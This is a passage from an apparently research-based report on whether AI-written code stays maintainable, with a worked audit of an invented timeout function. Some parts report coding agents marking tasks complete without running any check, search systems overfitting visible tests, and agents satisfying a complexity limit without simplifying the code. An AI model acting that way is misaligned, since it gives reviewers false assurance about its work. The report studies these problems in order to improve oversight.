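With a penalty of 0.001 per line, a change that adds 20 lines has to raise the score by more than 0.02. If the penalty is too high, the search rejects useful code. FunSearch avoids this risk by using length only to choose between programs with identical results on every test input, building on the shorter ones more often. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade simplicity, which helps account for code that is short but cryptic. The search can use the grade as an extra score or discard programs that fail it.

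Favoring simpler code may even improve results. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), which uses a language model to design parts of a search for mathematical formulas, found that overlong code could stall progress, and that controlling its length improved both the search and the code's readability. *DiSciPLE* (2025) simplifies every program before returning it to the pool. It removes unused code, then any calculated quantity whose weight in the final answer is less than about 5% of the largest weight. The second step changes the program's output slightly, so the simplified version needs its own test.

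Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) instructs its agent to prefer simple code. According to Karpathy's announcement, reposted by Garry's List, the agent edits about 630 lines of code for training a small language model. Each version trains for exactly five minutes, and the agent keeps the changes that lower the model's error. The person edits only the instructions. Under these instructions, according to an explainer by Verdent, a tiny gain doesn't justify ugly complexity, and deleting code without losing performance is always an improvement.

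The rule lets the agent decide what counts as "tiny" or "ugly", and its effect on the final result is unknown without matching runs that omit it. But there is a good statistical reason for it. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, results vary a little by chance, and the agent keeps any change that beats the best result so far. On average, about four changes will set a new record by luck. Each leaves useless code behind, and a rule against small gains from added code would reject most of them.

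### Clear steps and an explained result

Code can be easy to follow even when nobody knows why it works. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, criticizes AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices as a set of numbers whose optimality no human can explain. This criticism is partly fair, although Novikov and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal. Anyone can expand its 48 multiplications and confirm that the answer is right, but this doesn't explain why 48 are enough. *ResearchEVO* also calls the scheduling rule a black-box improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the rule being a formula of four terms.

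The optimizer Lion is a similar case with more at stake. Its cleaned code is eight short lines that a programmer can follow. Chen and colleagues' intuition is that Lion succeeds because keeping only the sign of each adjustment adds noise, which helps the network cope with new data. In one test, an image classifier trained with Lion made more errors on its training data than one trained with the usual optimizer, yet was 2 percentage points more accurate on new images. No one could have predicted this from the code. Lion's advantage shrank when each training step used fewer than 64 examples, and it wasn't statistically significant on some large language datasets.

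A reviewer approving a change first needs code whose steps are clear. From those steps, the reviewer can tell what the code can read and alter, what happens in unusual cases, and whether it does anything besides its job. For the scheduling rule, clear steps and a measured gain were enough, because a mistake could only waste capacity.

An explanation matters more when the code will run under conditions that the tests didn't cover, because good scores are a poor guide to how it will perform there. On Pelleriti and colleagues' contest problems, two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, meaning gains on the visible tests didn't carry over to the hidden ones. On one problem, a system raised its visible score and lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests. If an AI system proposes a new optimizer for its own successor, the training run will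 almost certainly be larger than any of the tests, so a reviewer should want an explanation of why the gain would last.

When there is no such account, the reviewer can ask for a list of the conditions under which the code was tested and a check that stops it from running under any others. For the packing rule, the check is one line of code that confirms the bin capacity is still 150.

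## Whether machine-written codebases stay maintainable

A change can be clear, correct and well tested and still leave a codebase slightly harder to work on. Suppose an agent writes a function to parse dates without noticing that the project already has one. A reviewer who sees only the diff will find nothing wrong. If one change in twenty adds a duplicate like this, the project has ten surplus functions after two hundred changes, and anyone who fixes a bug in an original has to know to check the copies too. Studies of single changes therefore can't show what a codebase will be like after agents have worked on it for a year.

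### Writing again what already exists

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to measure this kind of redundancy. They used pull requests to popular Python projects from AIDev, a public dataset that researchers have also used to study review. Because the measurement needs a lot of computing, they limited it to 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI, a framework for building agents.

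They first had a model turn every function already in the project into a list of numbers, such that functions with similar jobs get similar lists. They did the same for each function that a pull request added, leaving out functions that had only moved or changed name. A pull request's score is the closest match between any new function and any old one:

`redundancy = max over new f and old g of cos(f, g)`

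Here `cos` is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The two groups were almost the same on the usual measures. Both added about 23 lines per changed file, and hardly any of their changes were complex.

The near doubling may overstate the problem. Because the score is a maximum, a pull request with more new functions is more likely to score high. If each new function had a 10% chance of closely resembling an old one, a pull request with five new functions would have a 41% chance of at least one match. Huang and colleagues don't report adjusting for this. Their data also comes from one project, which is weak evidence for a general figure.

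Huang and colleagues also had a model classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral, but those on agents' code showed less anger and disgust, and more joy and sadness, than those on people's code. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so redundancy builds up unnoticed. That could be true, but tone is poor evidence of what a reviewer noticed. People have little reason to get angry with a program, and a reviewer who politely writes "please use the existing helper" has still noticed the redundancy. How often reviewers objected to the redundant functions would be better evidence.

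*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimates that code complexity and warnings from code-checking tools rose after projects adopted coding agents, but that the effects on duplication were small and inconsistent. The two results may be compatible, because many duplicate detectors look for matching text and would miss a function that an agent had rewritten in different code.

### After the merge

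If agents' code were much harder to maintain, projects should be reverting and rewriting it more often. GitClear's early industry reports, based on millions of changed lines, suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more. But these reports measured aggregate trends, so they are weaker evidence than studies that record who opened each pull request.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted 11.5% of those written by people, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 10.5% of Claude Code's, 11.4% of Cursor's, 12.5% of GitHub Copilot's and 14.5% of Devin's. Only Codex's and Devin's rates differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain. These rates probably include some reverts of other work, because Kraishan looked for revert messages in later commits (saved changes) to the file that each pull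 request had changed most, and such a message could refer to someone else's change to that file.

Kraishan also reports that Claude Code's changes needed far less follow-up for their size, with a median of 0.5 later commits to the most-changed file per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people's changes. But the median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. At those sizes, both rates work out to between two and three follow-up commits, so most of the apparent advantage comes from dividing by a larger line count.

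Results like these depend heavily on how researchers count, as Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and compared how long agents' and people's lines lasted before someone modified them, running the analysis in 88 defensible ways. In almost all of the analyses, lines from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than people's, though the size of the difference varied.

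For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. When each line counted as separate evidence, Devin's lines seemed to need changing sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But this method counts one commit that reformats a 5,000-line file as 5,000 separate decisions to change something. When the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than shuffling the labels produced.

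Xia and Miller followed code in 182 projects for a year. Lines written by AI agents disappeared at about the same rate as lines written by people, but needed bug fixes at 1.49 times the human rate. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that the bug-fix result depends on how bug fixes are identified.

Code survival is an imperfect measure of quality. A line may last because it's good, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it. Still, the repository studies don't show the sharp rise in rework that early critics predicted. But most of the agents they cover date from 2025, and technical debt that builds up slowly might not show within 90 days.

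### Giving the code to someone else

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability more directly, in an experiment that gave people the same task on different code. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. Then 75 new participants, working without AI, each extended one of the resulting programs. They didn't choose whether they got code written with AI or without it.

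Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who inherited code written without AI took 173. The difference wasn't statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. Code quality after the second phase didn't differ significantly either, on a measure sold by CodeScene, the lead author's employer.

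The experiment makes a large penalty for AI-assisted code unlikely, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. With 75 people, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The work dates from late 2024, when developers mostly used assistants that suggest code rather than agents that write whole changes.

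Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a similar test with agents as the maintainers. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and deleted the code inside the functions that each task would later change. An agent rewrote those functions, and its version had to pass the existing tests. The agent then attempted the benchmark task twice, once on its own version and once on the human-written one.

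The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, equally well in one and better in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where its success rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. When the two versions of a task led to different outcomes, agents did better on the human-written version 64% of the time. The drop averaged about four percentage points for bug fixes and eight for refactoring.

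Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain which version would do better. The best clues were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. For example, a human-written function might raise an error when given an empty file, while the agent's version returns an empty list. Both pass the current tests, but a later feature may rely on the error.

The set-up gives the human code some advantages. The later task and its tests come from the human project, so they may depend on details of the human version. That version may also have been in the models' training data. Patel and colleagues also had to discard any agent version that already solved the later task, which could remove some of the agents' better work. The gap is probably real but smaller than the headline figure.

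### Hundreds of lines later

Those experiments add one change to existing code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that builds a program from nothing and extends its own work over three to eight stages. In one of the 36 problems, the agent writes a program that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searching by code structure, then fixing what the search finds, and finally three more languages. The agent can't see the tests or later requirements, and it doesn't keep its earlier conversation, so it has to work from the code alone. Of the tests described so far, this is the closest to an agent that keeps editing its own scaffold.

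Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. They tested 15 models: four from Anthropic, six from OpenAI, and Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The table shows some of them beside 473 open-source Python projects:

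| Code written by | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Open-source projects | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

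Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects' histories. The human figure is just above the 50% expected by chance, so the mature projects roughly held steady while the agents' programs got worse. In one run, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. The function handled each of seven options twice because the model never moved the shared steps into a helper.

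The low pass rates overstate the problem, because every stage repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can fail all the later stages. GPT 5.5 passed 67% when only the core tests for each new stage were counted. The comparison with human projects is also uneven. An agent wrote the small programs in a few sittings and nobody reviewed them, so they differ from established projects in many ways.

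Asking for better code helped at the start, but in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate. When the instructions listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for human projects. With those instructions, the share of stages in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Some of that drop may come from selection, since the baseline is each model's best run. The study tested two prompts, and neither included a separate turn for cleaning up the code, which would be an obvious next test.

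Opinion at Anthropic is more favourable. The company reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their human colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. It expects Claude's code to be better within the year. These are a company's opinions of its own product, and they fit poorly with the erosion scores in the table, which didn't improve from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7. But Anthropic's engineers steer and review Claude's work, which may prevent much of the decay that appears when an agent works alone. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, may also do better than any that Orlanski and colleagues tested.

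### Code that nobody on the team knows

No one on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the codebase. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) cites case studies from 1988 in which no single developer understood the whole system either, but knowledge of it was spread among several people. The paper calls the loss of that shared understanding "cognitive debt". Ten engineers who each know a different tenth of the code can together reason about all of it, but they can't if an agent wrote six of those tenths and nobody studied them.

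An Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), some developers knowingly accepted working code before they could explain it. When a bug appeared later, they gave it back to the AI and relied on regression tests to check the fix. This solved the immediate problem, but they understood the code no better when the next bug appeared.

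Two experiments measured how much understanding people lose. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method by themselves and another with a chatbot running Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. The researchers then planted faults in both methods, and in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them:

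| Code | Faults found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Using the chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the later search for faults. But they missed 20% of the faults in the chatbot's code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and in real software the extra missed faults could easily take up more than ten minutes. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the code, compared with 34% in the chatbot's. They were tested within the same session, so the advantage of having written the code might shrink after a few months.

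An engineer who merges an agent's work without studying it is probably closer to the last row than the middle one. Even in this study, where participants had to prompt the chatbot and get the result working, ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self."

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared a coding agent with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, both running GPT-4.1. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a gap researchers conventionally call large. Those who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least. Students still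 preferred the agent to the chatbot.

All the students then had to extend their programs without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because its members started from more complete programs. Balepur and colleagues found that among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse. This comparison calls for some caution, because a student who got equally far without an agent was probably a better programmer, and a twelve-question quiz on background knowledge can only partly correct for this. The lower scores on the comprehension questions are stronger evidence of a loss.

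Both experiments used short tasks and older models, and neither followed a team over time. They show that people understand code less well when a machine writes it for them, but they don't measure how much a company loses when a machine writes a million lines of its code. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggest limiting the size of pull requests, recording the reasons for decisions and requiring developers to show that they understand a change before it merges. One warns that a plausible explanation from an AI doesn't necessarily leave a person with lasting understanding.

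### If machines do the maintaining

Much of this would matter less if agents could maintain messy code as easily as clean code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested whether they can, using six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had far more faults of style and structure. In one pair, an automatic checker found 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

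The AI succeeded equally often on both versions. On clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the checker, so the equal success rate is more believable because it is less convenient for them. But both versions in each pair had the same architecture, so the experiment can't show what happens when the design itself is wrong, such as when a search program has Python built into every function and then has to support C++.

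An agent might also replace bad code instead of maintaining it. According to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026), Shihipar of the Claude Code team has become more willing to rewrite whole systems if they have good tests. The old code then serves as a specification, sometimes the only complete one, so nobody has to remember every special case. Shihipar's example is Bun, the software that runs Claude Code. Anthropic already uses a new version internally, written in the programming language Rust. If rewriting becomes that easy, a tangled codebase is only a temporary problem.

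Old code is an unreliable specification because it contains bugs as well as intended rules. Suppose a billing program refuses refunds after 13 days. An agent can reproduce this exactly in a new language, but someone has to know whether the company promised 14. If nobody recorded the reason for the limit and nobody understands the code, the rewrite will preserve any mistake.

People also still did most of the maintenance in the projects researchers have studied. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents had created, according to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab. Their own data also show people making most of the changes to agents' code, by every measure they used. That share will probably fall as teams hand over more of the work. Even then, results from Patel and colleagues suggest that agents can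 also find other agents' code harder to build on.

Readable code also helps people review changes to an AI system's own scaffold. If only the agent can follow the scaffold, a person asked to approve a change has to rely on tests and the agent's explanation. A team could let agents maintain most of the code however works best for them, but require that the approval rules, the permissions and the programs that evaluate changes stay short enough for a new engineer to read in an afternoon.

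## How to audit machine-generated code

A team can require its approval rules to stay short enough for a new engineer to read, but somebody still has to check that a new engineer can follow them. An audit does this for one piece of code or for a sample from a whole system:

1. Fix the scope. Write down which version of which code is under audit, what it is for, where it came from and what evidence shows that it works.
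2. Measure its size, complexity and duplication.
3. Simplify it by removing whatever has no effect.
4. Test whether a reader can predict what it will do.
5. Test whether a newcomer can change it, and whether the tests would notice a mistake.
6. Sample its behaviour on real inputs. For a whole system, sample changes and functions.
7. Report what the audit found and what it left out.

The example here is an invented function, and the numbers about it are invented too. Suppose an AI agent keeps losing web searches to its ten-second limit. Instead of allowing thirty seconds for every site, it writes itself a function that sets the limit from each site's record:

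```
 1  def pick_timeout(site, log, time_left):
 2      times = []
 3      for entry in log:
 4          if entry.site == site:
 5              if entry.ok:
 6                  times.append(entry.seconds)
 7      if times:
 8          times.sort()
 9          limit = times[int(0.9 * len(times))]
10          limit = 1.5 * limit + 0.37
11      else:
12          limit = 10
13      if limit < 10:
14          limit = 10
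15      if limit > 30:
16          limit = 30
17      if limit > time_left:
18          limit = time_left
19      if limit > 30:
20          limit = 30
21      return limit
```

For each past search, the log records the site, how many seconds the search ran, and whether an answer arrived (`ok`). The function takes a value near the slow end of the site's past search times, adds 50%, and keeps the result between 10 and 30 seconds and within the time left for the task.

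### Where the code came from

Before reading the function, the auditor writes down its purpose, which is to give slow sites more than ten seconds, up to thirty, without overrunning the task. Otherwise the auditor has nothing to compare the code's behaviour with.

The auditor next checks the record of origin. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, suggest asking which agent, session and model produced this exact version, on whose instruction, and whether the evidence that it works is newer than the last change. They also suggest checking that the record is complete, has not been tampered with and contains no sensitive data. For `pick_timeout`, the record identifies the model, the conversation and the engineer who asked the agent to stop losing searches. It also shows that the agent's four tests passed at 14:02 and that the agent last edited the function at 14:09. Because those results are for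 an earlier version, the auditor runs the tests again, and all four pass.

Coding agents' edits may often go unchecked. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 sessions with a coding agent, all from Khan's own workstation, and divided them into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. They estimate that 23.4% of the 893 episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after an edit, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the mark.

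A rule-based program looked for the checks. Its first version put the unverified share at 42.1%, partly because it didn't recognise informal checks such as loading the changed module. The final version put it at 25.1%. Khan then inspected 30 episodes with each label and found that 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones were right, which gives the corrected estimate:

`0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 = 0.234`

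The 95% confidence interval is 17.1% to 35.7%, and the data cover one developer's work with one product. The program couldn't detect tests the developer ran by hand outside the agent, so some "unverified" episodes may have been checked. But "verified" means only that a check ran, whether or not it passed, and only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. Comparing two timestamps takes an auditor a minute, so it is worth doing whatever the general rate is.

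Ordinary code history often doesn't show where code came from. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that `git blame`, the usual command for finding who last changed a line, doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft open format for recording this, along with the model and the conversation. Cognition (2026), which supports the format, describes linking each change to a conversation and a range of lines. Thoughtworks rated the format as something to assess, so a team can't yet count on its tools to support it.

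Many teams use a simpler method, naming the agent in a line at the end of the commit message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that this line can become separated from the code when someone merges several commits into one or copies code elsewhere. Auditors should therefore check that the record still matches the code they are reviewing. SLSA's *Source*, part of an open standard for software supply chains, describes tamper-resistant records of the process behind each revision, which offer stronger protection.

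A record can also have gaps that nobody notices. In a study of student projects, *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) estimated how complete the session records were from the share of agents' commits that fell within two hours of a recorded session. If only 60% do, the other 40% probably came from unsaved sessions. This calculation misses code that a student generated but didn't declare.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written session summaries shortened or obscured the account of how the agent made its decisions. Full logs, however, can contain secrets. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 16 of their 45 sessions. Their tool avoids storing such strings by discarding the content and keeping a chain of event records. These records show when a test ran, but not why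 the agent chose, for example, a limit of thirty seconds. A team that needs the reasons has to keep the conversations, remove secrets from them and restrict who can read them.

### Three measures

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code. To calculate it, draw a node for each block of statements that always runs together and an edge for each possible step from one block to another. Then

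`M = E − N + 2P`

where `M` is the complexity, `E` the number of edges, `N` the number of nodes and `P` the number of separate functions in the drawing. `pick_timeout` has 24 edges and 17 nodes, so `M` is 24 − 17 + 2 = 9. For a single function, it is quicker to count the decisions and add one. This one has seven `if` statements and a loop.

The duplication rate is

`D = lines that also appear elsewhere / all lines`

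Lines 15 and 16 are identical to lines 19 and 20. The project also has a helper function, `percentile`, that contains lines 8 and 9 almost word for word. So six of the 21 lines (29%) are duplicates. A tool that ignored matches shorter than five lines would report zero, so an auditor has to state the minimum match length.

The Maintainability Index combines several measures into one number:

`MI = 171 − 5.2 × ln V − 0.23 × G − 16.2 × ln L`

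Here `ln` is the natural logarithm, `G` is the cyclomatic complexity again and `L` is the number of lines. `V` is the Halstead volume, a measure of how much a program contains: the total number of symbols, names and numbers multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of how many different ones there are. Under one common way of counting, `pick_timeout` has 88 in total and 33 different ones, so `V` is 88 × 5.04, or about 444. The index is then

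`171 − 31.7 − 2.1 − 49.3 = 87.9`

Microsoft's *Code metrics* documentation rescales the index to run from 0 to 100, which turns 87.9 into 51. Microsoft marks scores of 20 or above green, meaning "good maintainability".

Nearly all of the index depends on length. Doubling the number of lines lowers it by 11.2 points before rescaling, as much as adding 49 decisions. Scores from different tools may not be comparable. DCM's *Maintainability Index (MI)*, the documentation for another code checker, uses 10.2 in place of 16.2, which would raise this function's score from 51 to 62.

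### What the measures miss

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested whether numbers like these predict how well people understand code. Sixty-three developers and students read Java methods of 30 to 70 lines. Anyone who said they understood a method then answered three questions about it from memory, such as what a name stood for or why the method called another one. The study compared the resulting 444 evaluations with 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the reader's experience.

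None of the measures came close to predicting understanding. The strongest correlation was about 0.16. Combining the measures helped somewhat, but in 33% of cases the best model still wrongly predicted whether a reader would answer at least two of the three questions correctly. Predictions of reading time were typically off by about two minutes, even though the average reading took less than two and a half minutes.

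Asking people whether they understand isn't a safe substitute for testing them. Readers said they had understood in about 69% of the evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they said so but then got at least two questions wrong, so nearly three in ten claims of understanding were mistaken.

A newer measure, Cognitive Complexity, better predicts how long code takes to read. It adds a point for each break in the code's linear flow and extra points for breaks nested inside others. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined about 24,000 evaluations from ten experiments. The measure had a correlation of 0.54 with reading time but only −0.13 with correct answers, possibly because people make up for difficult code by reading longer. A high score is therefore a reason to allow more time for review, but a low score is little evidence that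 a reviewer will understand the code correctly.

Measures look more useful when researchers compare them with experts' opinions of whole files. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) used 304 Java files that professional developers had rated. Flagging every file with a Maintainability Index below 20 found 55% of the files that the experts considered hard to maintain, and 36% of the flags were false alarms. Flagging every file over 275 lines found 71%, and 13% of the flags were false alarms. CodeScene's measure did best overall at flagging bad files. Two of the three researchers work at CodeScene, but no vendor gains from a good result for a plain line count.

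These results are compatible with Scalabrino's. Files vary widely in length and experts dislike long ones, so length alone predicts much of their judgment. Among methods of similar length, it predicts little. An auditor can reasonably use line counts to choose which files to open, but not to decide whether anyone understands them.

Total scores can also hide new kinds of problems. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared code written by people with code written by language models across 2,735 programming scenarios. Overall readability was similar, but the faults were different. A checklist based on human coding habits may therefore miss what makes a model's code hard to read.

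A fixed limit causes another problem when the agent knows about it. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), a program flagged each function that an agent had just changed if its cyclomatic complexity was above 6. The agents mostly complied, and on one set of tasks at least 94% of the flagged functions ended up within the limit.

An agent can meet a limit on function complexity without making the code simpler. For example, `pick_timeout` has eight decisions and a complexity of 9. Splitting it into two functions with four decisions each gives both a complexity of 5, but a reader still has to follow all eight decisions and now has to jump between functions. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by merging every function that was used only once back into the code that called it. For three of the four models, 3% to 46% of the improvement remained on one benchmark and 8%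 to 18% on another. They also found no detectable effect on whether the code worked, though their tasks may have been too short for tidier code to make a difference.

Splitting a long function can be worthwhile if each part has a clear job and a good name, but a complexity score doesn't distinguish a good split from a bad one. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) notes more generally that cyclomatic complexity indicates how code is built and isn't a validated measure of how easy it is to maintain. For `pick_timeout`, the measures give the auditor two things to check, the duplicated lines and the unusual constant in the code beside them, but no reason to reject it.

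### Take something out

A good way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what changes. The auditor deletes one part at a time, reruns the tests, and replays 2,000 recorded calls to the function to compare the old and new limits.

Deleting lines 19 and 20 changes none of the 2,000 results. A replay can't prove that a part never matters, but here a reviewer can prove it by reading the code. The limit is at most 30 after line 16, and line 18 can only lower it, so line 20 can never run and both lines can be removed.

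Removing `+ 0.37` lowers 700 of the limits by up to 0.37 seconds. No test fails, and no recorded answer arrived between the old and new limits. The conversation with the agent contains no reason for the constant. Automated searches leave many such numbers behind, and agents can do the same when they adjust code until a test passes. The auditor removes the constant in a separate change because removing it alters behaviour.

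Deleting lines 17 and 18 changes only four results in 2,000. In all four, the search would have run past the task's deadline without them, so the lines stay in the code. The auditor has to look at which results changed as well as how many, because rare effects are easy to mistake for no effect.

With the helper in place of the duplicated lines, the function becomes:

```
def pick_timeout(site, log, time_left):
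    times = [e.seconds for e in log if e.site == site and e.ok]
    if times:
        limit = 1.5 * percentile(times, 0.9)
    else:
        limit = 10
    return min(max(limit, 10), 30, time_left)
```

| | As the agent wrote it | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 21 | 7 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 9 | 5 |
| Duplication rate | 29% | 0% |
| Halstead volume | 444 | 238 |
| Maintainability Index (0–100) | 51 | 64 |

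Someone should check code that an agent has simplified. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) found that the Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of commits that agents had made to improve readability, and that the code usually got longer and more complex. Because the index falls mostly when code gets longer, some of those commits may have helped readers, for instance by spreading a cramped expression over several lines. Finding out requires testing how easily people can read the code.

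### Ask a reader to predict

Three engineers who have never seen the function read the simplified version and a description of its purpose, then predict its output for five inputs without running it. The first four inputs match the agent's own tests, which the engineers haven't seen.

| Past searches of the site | Time left | Predictions | Actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
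| Ten answers after 4 s | 60 s | 10, 10, 6 | 10 |
| Ten answers after 8 s | 60 s | 12, 12, 12 | 12 |
| Ten answers after 8 s | 5 s | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Ten timeouts after 10 s | 60 s | 15, 15, 30 | 10 |

One engineer forgot the ten-second minimum, an ordinary slip. The last row is more serious because everybody got it wrong in the same direction. They expected a site that always times out to get more time, since that is the function's purpose. But the function uses only searches that succeeded (`and e.ok`). A site that always needs 14 seconds never succeeds within ten, so it never enters the record and its limit stays at ten seconds.

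The agent's original version has the same fault. All four tests pass, every measure is acceptable, and the simplification raised the Maintainability Index by 13 points without fixing the fault. When several readers make the same wrong prediction, the auditor should compare the code with its stated purpose before blaming the readers.

The inputs have to include awkward cases, such as an empty list, a value at the edge of a limit or a run of failures. Three readers are better than one because people differ in how well they understand the same code. Scalabrino and colleagues found that understanding varied slightly more between readers of the same method than between methods read by the same person. In *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) attribute the poor accuracy of programs that predict code comprehension to this kind of noise. With only three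 readers, an auditor should pay more attention to the mistakes they share than to their average score.

### Time a small change

Predicting outputs shows that a reader can follow the code, but maintainers also have to change it. The auditor therefore asks someone who didn't write the code to make a small, realistic change, times the work and checks the result. For `pick_timeout`, a good task is to raise the maximum limit from 30 seconds to 45.

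Three engineers make the change correctly in the simplified version, taking two, three and five minutes. Three others attempt it in the agent's original and take four, six and nine minutes. Two of them change only lines 15 and 16, so lines 19 and 20, which had no effect before the edit, now cut every limit back to 30.

With three people on each side, the difference in time could easily be luck. The two failed edits are better evidence because anyone can see how the code caused them. A fair comparison of times would need more people, each working on both machine-written and human-written code of similar difficulty.

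None of the agent's tests would have caught the failed edits, which is a reason to test the tests too. The auditor plants small faults in the function, one at a time, and counts how many make a test fail. Oertel and colleagues used five kinds of fault in their experiment on comprehension: numbers off by one, altered conditions, altered arithmetic, swapped values from a fixed list, and altered control flow. These are a reasonable starting set, but an auditor should add faults typical of the program being audited.

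The four tests catch seven of ten faults planted in the simplified function, and three more tests would catch the rest. The tests miss a change in the maximum from 30 seconds to 31, because none of them goes near the maximum. They miss a switch from the slow end of the record to the fast end, because the past searches in each test all took the same time. They also miss the removal of `and e.ok`, because no test includes a failed search. The function is already wrong at that condition, and removing it would have brought the function closer to doing its job.

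Planted faults can also show whether a change's named owner knows the code. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people needed an average of 37 seconds per fault in code they had written themselves, 60 seconds in code they had produced with a chatbot and 109 seconds in code they had never seen. Each program had four or five faults, so participants couldn't stop at an expected number. An auditor could give the owner and a stranger the same faulty copy. If the owner does no better than the stranger, the approval record names someone who doesn't really know the code.

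### Sampling a system that never stops

The audit of `pick_timeout` would take perhaps three hours of people's time for 21 lines, so nobody can audit every change this thoroughly. Reviewers can give a random sample a quicker check and audit the suspicious ones in full. If a share `p` of all changes contains a serious fault, the chance that `n` randomly chosen changes contain none is `(1 − p)^n`. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

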